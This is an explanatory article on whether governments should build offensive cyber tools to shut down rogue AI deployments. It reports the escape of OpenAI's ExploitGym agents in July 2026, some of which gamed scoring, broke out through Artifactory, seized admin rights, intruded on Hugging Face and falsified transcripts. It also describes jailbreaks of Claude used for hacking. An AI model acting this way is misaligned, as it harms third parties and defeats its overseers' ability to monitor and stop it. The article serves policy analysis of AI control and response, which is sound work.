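# Disabling rogue AI deployments as a reason for governments to build offensive cyber tools

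## What would it mean for a government to disable a rogue AI?

A rogue deployment is an AI system running either outside the control of anyone entitled to run it or under the control of criminals. Most of the ways a government could stop one involve a phone call or a court order. The contested option is an offensive cyber operation, which means entering or disrupting someone else's computers without their consent, to gather information or cause an effect. Some people argue that governments should build the tools for this now, so they could break into the machines hosting a rogue deployment and shut it down. Others reply that governments would keep the tools long after any emergency and eventually use them against the AI programmes of rival states.

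Most work on AI risk concerned how to keep an AI system from getting loose, and writers came late to the question of what to do if one did. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) dates the most relevant work on that question to the preceding year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the design of an emergency response plan among about 400 open research questions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) soon went further, stating that authorities may need to quickly shut down a data centre running a rogue AI or an AI that a malicious actor is using for a large cyberattack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. By October 2026, after a summer of "rogue" AI incidents,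 lawmakers wanted kill switches. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that nobody has settled who would use such a switch, on what, or under which conditions.

### What there is to switch off

An AI model is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. The file does nothing until a person or a program loads the weights into the memory of a set of processors and starts them computing. This creates a running copy, and one file can be used to start any number of copies at once. The processors are called compute, and most of them are in data centres. To affect the world, a running copy also needs a network connection and usually accounts, such as email logins, cloud subscriptions and the access keys that let one program send commands to another. Somebody also has to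 pay for the machines, unless the system is running on stolen ones.

A government could target any of these parts, with different results. Stopping one running copy is easy but achieves little, because the weights are still on the disk and the copy can be restarted. Seizing the server also removes the disk, but does not affect copies on other servers. Deleting the weights is permanent only if every copy is deleted, and a government could not be sure of finding every copy if the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

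Compute is bulky and draws power, which seems to make it a better target, but running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that the sites able to host a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those able to produce one.

Cutting the network connection leaves the copy running but unable to reach anybody. Revoking its accounts works in a similar way, and companies already sell tools for this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agents need. The weakness of any such method is that the list of credentials may be incomplete. Colgan and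 colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators.

Gruetzemacher calls these results containment and neutralisation. Containment takes away a system's ability to operate freely, while neutralisation removes the threat, so that officials can turn the networks and data centres back on without also turning the AI back on. He imagines a system that has split its weights across thousands of household devices and left behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when the emergency measures are ending. This scenario is speculative, and he concedes that a model running in this way might be hopelessly slow. In a more ordinary case, the AI returns without having planned to, because somebody restores a server from a backup that contains its weights.

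Disabling an AI system also does not necessarily stop harm already under way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. Switching off an AI system does not recall payments it has sent or software it wrote that other companies have since installed.

### Out-of-control AI and criminally operated AI

The term "rogue deployment" covers two different situations. One is an out-of-control AI, which acts against its operators' intentions and which they cannot or do not stop. The other is a criminally operated AI, where criminals run the AI and it does what they want.

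Definitions of an out-of-control AI differ in how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for systems that are outside anyone's control and that people could bring back only at extreme cost, or not at all. The definition in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), covers any system that operates outside human control and in ways that its developers or users did not intend. This broader definition includes an agent that leaves a test environment and that an engineer stops ten minutes later. The difference matters when someone counts incidents to show how pressing the problem is, because an incident can meet Vermeer's definition and fall far short of the report's. According to the International AI Safety Report, a system that resisted recapture for long would need to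 hide its behaviour from oversight, plan and act on its own in complex environments, and evade the people trying to regain control.

Criminals are, in one respect, the easier problem. Misuse has an owner, as Colgan and colleagues put it, and an authority can order an owner to act. Police can arrest the people, prosecutors can threaten them with prison, banks can freeze their money, and a gang that sees its competitors go to jail may decide to do something else. None of this works in any obvious way on a program that has no owner. (Not everyone rules it out. Vermeer mentions deterring, coercing or persuading a rogue AI as options that he leaves aside, and Gruetzemacher thinks that credible containment plans might put off a system that was weighing up a bid for power.)

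An AI run by criminals is harder to disable in another respect. If the criminals stay free and keep a copy of the weights, they can rent new servers the day after a raid. An out-of-control AI would have to do this itself or find a person willing to do it.

The cases are not always distinct. Police usually can't arrest criminals whom a foreign government protects, just as they can't arrest a computer program. Victims also may not know in the first hours of an attack which kind they are facing. Participants in RAND's exercise found that they needed to properly establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

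### Who can stop it

Four parties can stop a rogue deployment: its operator, its host or supplier, a court or regulator, and a state that hacks the computers running it.

The operator, meaning the company or person running the system, can end the process. OpenAI rebuilt its procedure for doing this after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios reports that a monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes.

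The host owns the building or rents out the servers, and suppliers provide the cloud account, the network link or the electricity. Either can disconnect a customer without understanding anything about the AI. In a cooperative shutdown, an operator or host switches the system off without an intrusion, voluntarily or under legal order. Courts and regulators become involved when a company refuses or wants a legal order before cutting off a paying customer.

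Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six non-violent options, from monitoring up to disconnection from the electricity grid, and explain why each might fail. The developer cannot shut down copies on infrastructure it does not control. The data centre's operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time. Cutting every network path means reaching many private firms, and missing one path could leave the agent connected. Disconnecting the data centre from the grid may fail because backup generators keep it running or because the agent is using computers abroad.

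Their worked example shows how several of these failures could happen at once. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting money disguised as consulting fees. The model's developer has a contract with the firm but no technical control over the agent. The firm notices nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs.

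Even so, this is not yet a case for hacking. The hardware is in a known building in the United States with an identifiable owner, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms will not act, the realistic option is to go to court. Their list of escalating options, which covers only US domestic authority, does not include an intrusion by the state. But if the same servers were in a country whose government ignored the request, the options that depend on an American court would no longer be available. Advocates of offensive tools have this sort of case in mind.

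### What an offensive cyber tool does

An intrusion has four stages, and the word "tool" can refer to equipment for any of them.

Disabling a rogue AI begins with finding the physical machines it is running on. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing its internet address as one way to do this. They are hopeful about finding an AI that occupies a few data centres, but they think it could be "effectively impossible" to track down many copies running on home computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked machines).

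The intruder may then get in by using an exploit (code or a method that takes advantage of a software flaw) or by logging in with a stolen password.

The third stage is acting against the rogue deployment. This could mean shutting down the running copies, deleting the weights, locking the system out of its accounts, or just watching for a while to learn where the other copies are.

The last is keeping access to the system. An intruder who expects to return leaves an implant, which is hidden software that lets them get back in or act later. Continued access can be useful even for a single shutdown, because someone has to check that the AI does not reappear, and an intruder who has left the system can no longer see whether it has.

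The US Army is already seeking software that would do most of this without a human operator. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, describes US Army Cyber Command documents about an early-stage programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *Army Cyber Command ECHOTRIBBLE AI Agents* (2026), the agents would move through a foreign network from device to device, much like a computer worm, until they found their target. A document for contractors says that "neutralizing" a target could include disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

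Vermeer considers a very similar machine for a different purpose. His "hunter/killer AI", which nobody has built, would spread through networks to find a rogue AI and eradicate it. It would have to break into new systems and persist there, overpower an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control throughout. He doubts that it could do both of the last two, because the restrictions that keep it under control might also make it lose. But it could have the advantage of running on whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to find processors wherever it could.

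### The argument and the main objection

As a set of premises, the argument for preparing such tools runs as follows.

1. Some rogue deployments could do grave harm.
2. Operators, hosts and courts could not stop some of them in time.
3. A state could stop them by breaking into the computers on which they run.
4. It could do so only with tools that it had prepared in advance.
5. The benefit of having the tools outweighs the cost, including the cost of states using them against rivals.

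The argument depends on there being systems that are dangerous, beyond the reach of the law and open to intrusion, all at the same time. These properties tend to conflict, because an AI capable enough to evade its operators and the courts may evade hackers too. Colgan and colleagues say that cutting the power will probably fail against an agent able to set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, and the same reasoning applies to an intrusion. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world. That leaves systems on machines that a state can find and enter, where the owner or host will not switch the system off or cannot be made to in time. The strength of the argument depends on how common such cases are, which is an empirical question.

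The claim about advance preparation is easier to believe. Finding a usable flaw in well-defended software takes time, and the flaw stops being useful once the manufacturer repairs it, so a government could not rely on a stockpile of old exploits. It would need to keep tools, access, staff and legal authority ready in peacetime for use at short notice. Barnett and colleagues also insist on building shutdown infrastructure before anyone needs it, but they mainly mean keeping track of chips and putting controls into hardware. "Pervasive cyber weapons" appear in their paper only as a possible subject of research, for the case of an AI that has spread across personal computers.

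The main objection is to the fifth premise, even if all of this is true. Software that can find and destroy model weights on a guarded server will work no matter who owns the server. Rogue deployments that call for it may be rare or may never occur. But rival AI projects, meaning those that another state runs, backs or regards as a national asset, are always present, and a government that believes it is losing a race will be constantly tempted to use the software against them. On this view, governments would build the tools for emergencies but use them against rivals. Rivals could also react before any attack. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

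Both sides can cite ECHOTRIBBLE, which the Army wants for hacking adversaries. Advocates can argue that weapons of this kind are coming anyway, and that preparing for rogue AI adds little to the danger. Objectors can reply that if the tools are coming anyway, nobody needs rogue AI as a reason to build them, and that adding that reason would mainly expand the budget and the list of permitted targets.

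## Has an AI system ever escaped its operators, and who stopped it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. This is probably the best-documented case of an out-of-control AI so far. It meets Vermeer's broad definition but falls well short of the one in the International AI Safety Report, because the models acted on other people's machines while still running on OpenAI's hardware, where OpenAI could switch them off.

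### How the agents got out

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each one received a piece of flawed software and had to write a working exploit, then retrieve a secret string (a "flag") as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and an internal research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, read about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model.

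Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August 2026 that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days, began looking for ways to cheat.

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could request software packages from Artifactory, an internal service that did. They found flaws that let them send other requests through it. They also discovered that they could leave each other notes there, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

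Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face believed they had come to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first evening and received full marks.

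### The sequence of events

OpenAI had warnings. Agents in a training run got onto the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and investigators found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the hole it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

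Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. The next day they took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Early Saturday 11 July, the agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal its own credentials, and by that afternoon they were running commands on the company's servers. By Sunday they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

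They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers was small. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared connected to the tests.

The attack shrank sharply before anyone had knowingly acted against it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the main coordinators were gone. The investigators think an outside process killed them, but did not examine how those runs ended. OpenAI's chronology lists no decision to stop anything that night.

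On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems and contacted Modal to get them locked out of the customer's application too. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of Hugging Face's security systems had picked up signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them in time. The remaining agents did not resist. One found its access had stopped working, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait.

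Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. At that point the company knew that the intruder was an AI agent system, but not which model it ran on. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

OpenAI's agents were still active, now inside OpenAI's own network. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security tools. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so and had also found the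 name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI learned of its role from this exchange and made it public on 21 July.

Even then, shutting the model down completely took time. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported stopping all work with that family of models and locking away the weights, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

Press accounts differ on how long the incident lasted. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days. The actions that Hugging Face reconstructed run from 9 July to 13 July, about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its systems. More than eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and when OpenAI began switching them off, and this longer interval matters more for the question of who can stop a rogue AI.

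Smaller escapes seem to be fairly common. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions.

### What a state intrusion tool would have added

Even if the US government had owned an effective tool for breaking into computers and deleting AI systems, and Hugging Face had asked for help on 13 July, it is hard to say which computers the government would have used it on.

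The attack appeared to come from Modal's customer and from public websites. The agents never set up their own server, noze notes, and instead passed their commands through text-sharing sites, services for testing web requests, and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Hacking any of these would have meant attacking a bystander. Deleting everything on the Modal application would not have affected the models, which were running at OpenAI. OpenAI would presumably have responded if contacted.

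An intrusion can also gather information, and that seems a little more useful here because for a week nobody knew whose agents these were. But Hugging Face obtained some of the agents' logs from the Modal application during what it calls its "counter-intervention", and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. A server name in the victim's own evidence finally showed whose agents they were. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, and if they had compared technical details that day, they might have worked this out three days earlier.

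Schneier says that this would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. The people able to shut it down would then have been in another country, under a government that might deny everything. A tool for breaking into their data centre would have an obvious use in that situation. Using it would also mean that one state was breaking into another's leading AI company, based on an attribution that in the real case took a week and needed the operator's help.

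### Attackers who use AI on purpose

Criminals and spies have also used AI models to carry out intrusions. Here the question is who can take the model away from them.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to cooperate by telling it that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. It then used the agent to target about 30 organisations, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with humans stepping in at a handful of decision points, though the AI's output overstated its findings and sometimes included made-up credentials. Because the model ran on Anthropic's service, Anthropic could cut off the group's access. It banned the accounts over about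 ten days as it identified them, and notified the affected organisations.

The intrusions into Mexican government agencies looked more like ordinary crime. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, reported in February 2026 that an unknown person had used Claude for about a month, starting in December 2025, to break into the agencies and steal around 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. Gambit did not tie the person to any government. Claude objected at first but then complied, and the hacker turned to ChatGPT for help when Claude got stuck. Anthropic again banned the accounts, but only after the hacker had taken the data.

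In both cases the AI company could cut off the attackers' access to the model by closing an account, more quickly and completely than anyone could by hacking in. An intelligence agency might still have wanted to break into the attackers' computers to learn who they were or see what they had stolen. Agencies did that long before anybody worried about rogue AI, and it doesn't require a tool built to find and delete model weights.

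An attacker whose account is closed can open another or switch to a different company's model. The attacker can also download a model's weights and run them on rented or stolen machines. No AI company could then cut off the attacker's access to the model, although the owner of the machines still could.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own hardware. An attacker could do the same. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder was using a hosted model or a downloaded one. A government would need to know that before deciding whether to call a company or prepare an intrusion.

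### Was slow detection the real bottleneck?

One reading of these cases is that the AI was easy to stop but hard to notice. In July, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to raise the alert that led to the shutdown, then less than six hours to start switching the agents off. Hugging Face missed the signals over a weekend, but removed the intruders once it understood what was happening. If this reading is right, spending on monitoring, and on ways for victims and AI companies to compare evidence quickly, would do more than spending on exploits.

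On 27 June, OpenAI's responders detected the problem and understood a good deal of it, but let the test continue. On 5 July they found that agents had seized administrator rights, and two days later they restarted similar tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing the signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though another team had observed it in May. Better sensors would only partly fix this, because continuing despite the evidence is a failure of judgement. An outside authority with the power to order a pause might help, but a state hacking team would not, unless the government was prepared to use it against OpenAI.

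OpenAI now says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but the company tuned its monitoring with hindsight. The next case may also be harder to read. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. These falsifications were small tests, aimed at a scorer the agents imagined rather than at people.

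Supporters of offensive tools can reply that all of these were mild cases. OpenAI, Modal and Hugging Face all wanted the agents to stop. The agents were pursuing a good score and showed no sign of trying to survive or to avoid being switched off. They also depended entirely on OpenAI's processors, which is why the agents leading the attack could be stopped at once. An AI that was trying to survive, or whose operators were protecting it, would have none of these weaknesses.

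By 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster and credentials for the security software that was supposed to watch them. It is an open question what they would have done with different aims, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded it from their investigation. The events of that day also show that stopping the running agents does not remove everything they leave behind. In a separate test, a different model came across signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights.

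OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects that many other models, including ones that anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident might be the last such warning we get.

The record so far contains no case in which a known AI system was running on a known machine and everyone able to switch it off refused, though states could still need to hack a rogue AI in the future.

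## How much can be shut down without hacking anyone?

The second premise of the argument was that operators, hosts and courts could not stop some rogue deployments in time. How often that is true depends on how much a government can shut down by asking or ordering. In June 2026 the US government used a letter to get a company to withdraw two leading AI models from every customer in the world.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

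On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it was complying but believed the order was a misunderstanding.

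Neither model had gone rogue. As Anthropic understood it, officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that got it to look for security flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, expressed a broader worry about military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

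This is about as fast as a cooperative shutdown gets, because one company ran the models, could cut off access for hundreds of millions of people by itself, and obeyed an order it thought was wrong.

The legal basis was shakier. Commerce relied on a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule that lets it require licences for exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had often sent chip firms similar private letters about particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. Commerce's advisory opinions since 2009 had also held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the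 order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

Export law is also poorly suited to stopping a rogue AI. The order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. If Commerce had sent OpenAI the same letter in July, foreign staff could have lost access to the model while the agents kept running in OpenAI's test system.

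Restoring the models took much longer than withdrawing them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but kept the controls in place for everyone else. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates the end of the order to 30 June, 18 days after it began. In return, according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed among other things to look actively for security risks and deal with them. If the danger was minor, customers lost two and a half weeks of service for little benefit, and the next company to get such a letter may ask for more evidence before it complies.

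### Noticing the problem and finding the machine

Officials in June knew which models they wanted off and who ran them. With a rogue deployment, somebody has to establish both.

The developer is mostly responsible for detection, testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that independent evaluators validate little of this work and that models may behave differently when they are being tested. If someone downloads a model's weights and alters them, the developer may see nothing. The July escape suggests that detection is also the slowest step.

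Someone then has to decide whether a strange event is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale. Isolated incidents in live products are Level 2, while Level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed and few options for containment remain. The July escape is hard to place on this scale. The agents did measurable harm and a few falsified their own transcripts, which are both Level 4 signs, but they were in a test, not a live product. A scale like this is better suited to tracking a trend over months than to deciding quickly whether to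 stop a run.

The next step is to find the computers. An internet address usually leads to a hosting company, and a cooperative one can check its records within hours to see which customer is using the machine. But the address can also point to bystanders, as happened in July.

Barnett and colleagues suggest making this easier with identity checks. Cloud providers would verify customers before renting them machines, much as banks verify account holders, and financial services and online job platforms might have to confirm that a customer is human. They also mention publicity campaigns asking people not to help rogue AI systems. These measures would probably seriously hinder a rogue AI that had to rent servers and earn money. But criminals already know how to get around identity checks by using false papers or paying someone to open an account. The checks also don't apply to machines the AI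 has hacked, since it doesn't have to rent them.

If authorities track where large collections of AI chips are, they know where to look for a rogue deployment and whom to call. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded methods of doing this by technical readiness. They gave their top grade, meaning no technological hurdles, to following shipments through manufacturers and distributors and to inspecting data centres. Chips that report their own location and monitoring of consumer hardware got the lowest grade, which is for ideas without a working prototype.

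A chip register may not work even without technological hurdles. At hearings in December 2026, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly reaching China through a customer called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped there. Shipping records are least reliable for buyers who want to hide something. Even a perfect register would show only where the chips are, and an AI that rents time on legitimate chips looks like any other customer until someone examines what it is doing.

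### Getting it switched off

A willing host can act on a request within hours, but a company that fears a lawsuit from its customer may want a court order first, which can take days. A formal request for legal help from another country commonly takes months.

Suspending the system means closing its accounts, stopping its machines, or both. The operator can do this fastest because it knows which processes belong to the AI. Even so, OpenAI's staff needed more than five hours to do it on 19 July. A hosting company that sees only a customer's rented server may have to disconnect the whole server, including parts unrelated to the AI.

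Gruetzemacher, who has the most detailed plan for this stage, sorts responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers anything up to closing a single data centre. Class 1 covers shutting down groups of data centres or cutting networks. In Class 2, authorities turn off critical infrastructure such as the power supply and accept catastrophic collateral damage. He suspects few incidents would fall just above Class 0, since a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three.

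He also proposes different responses to accidents and to AIs that are working to evade control. For accidents, such as many AI systems compounding each other's errors, he wants circuit-breakers that cut in automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. Companies could install these now with little political difficulty. Against an AI that is evading control, he wants a series of deliberate, escalating steps. Each step would need authorisation from a higher level of official than the last, and officials would keep it in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

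This scheme depends on knowing early which of the two is happening. The July agents fitted neither description well, since they were trying to get a good score. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, which is roughly where OpenAI had difficulty. A circuit-breaker would still have been a good idea, because if OpenAI's system had automatically cut the agents' network access when they reached the internet, nobody on call would have had to judge whether the test could continue.

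Turning off a server can destroy evidence that investigators need, because it wipes the working memory, which may hold the running copy of the AI, its latest instructions and the passwords it was using. The host or operator therefore has to copy the memory and disks first, or disconnect the machine and leave it running, and both take time that a victim may not have. Companies can prepare by storing records in advance, though these help only if they include what investigators need. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a change that it says has hurt it with customers. For evidence from abroad, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime obliges its members to staff a contact point around the clock and to preserve data quickly when another member asks, but Russia and China have not joined.

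### Looking for copies, then turning things back on

An operator searching for copies of a rogue AI can check its own storage in days, but it cannot check anyone else's, so it can never be certain that it has found them all. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own systems, at first overlooked a version of its model in July. A search across several companies would depend on each of them being as willing as OpenAI and better organised. Barnett and colleagues think watermarks in AI-written text might help identify and locate a rogue system. This seems more promising for a system that talks to people than for one that mostly writes code on stolen machines.

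Recovery comes last, and the owners of the affected systems carry it out. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until someone has verified that the threat is gone. In the worst cases, he writes, replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that it is gone, though he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential. Officials will always face pressure to restart early. He argues that stockpiling food and medicines and building spare capacity into the power supply would relieve some of that pressure and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown.

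Somani and colleagues caution that none of these steps may contain an AI that has gained control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped its operator but still depends on a few identifiable machines. Phone calls and orders work well during this period, and the July agents never got past it.

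### What the law allows

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law specifically for ordering the shutdown of a dangerous AI system. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers on new models. To compel developers, officials have to rely on the courts or stretch existing powers, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

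Several bills would create such a process. The most direct one came two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the test would be whether the system could cause "catastrophic harm".

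Three broader bills took a different approach. According to a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the bills. The original version, introduced jointly by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revision still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

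The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties, mandatory incident reports and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues say that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

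It is a little unfortunate that the power to halt would probably come before incident reporting and resident evaluators. That power would have added nothing in July, since OpenAI stopped its agents voluntarily once the right people understood the problem. The other two might have helped, because an outsider who learned of the alert on 27 June could have asked why the test was still running.

All of these bills mainly target the companies that build advanced models, so they would do little about a copy that a gang has already downloaded.

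Other governments also have tools they could use. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the provider for not complying. The Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider first, so the process is closer to a product recall than an emergency stop. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 when existing law would be too slow or too weak. These regulations can ban specified activities, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. That listing does not establish who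 would order a data centre to shut down, though the Chinese authorities could presumably make a domestic one comply without much trouble.

A government can use these powers to compel a foreign company only if the company also does business in that government's country. Gruetzemacher, who otherwise leaves geopolitics aside, writes that dealing with an entrenched system will require either international coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

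### What cooperation cannot reach

Four kinds of case are left over, and they differ a good deal in how far out of reach they are.

**Uncooperative jurisdictions.** The machine may be in a country whose government ignores a request to shut it down. Some states already tolerate criminal gangs that attack only foreigners. It is less clear that a state would shelter an AI that nobody controls, since the AI might attack that state's own networks next. The government might still refuse because it doubted the evidence or wanted to study the system.

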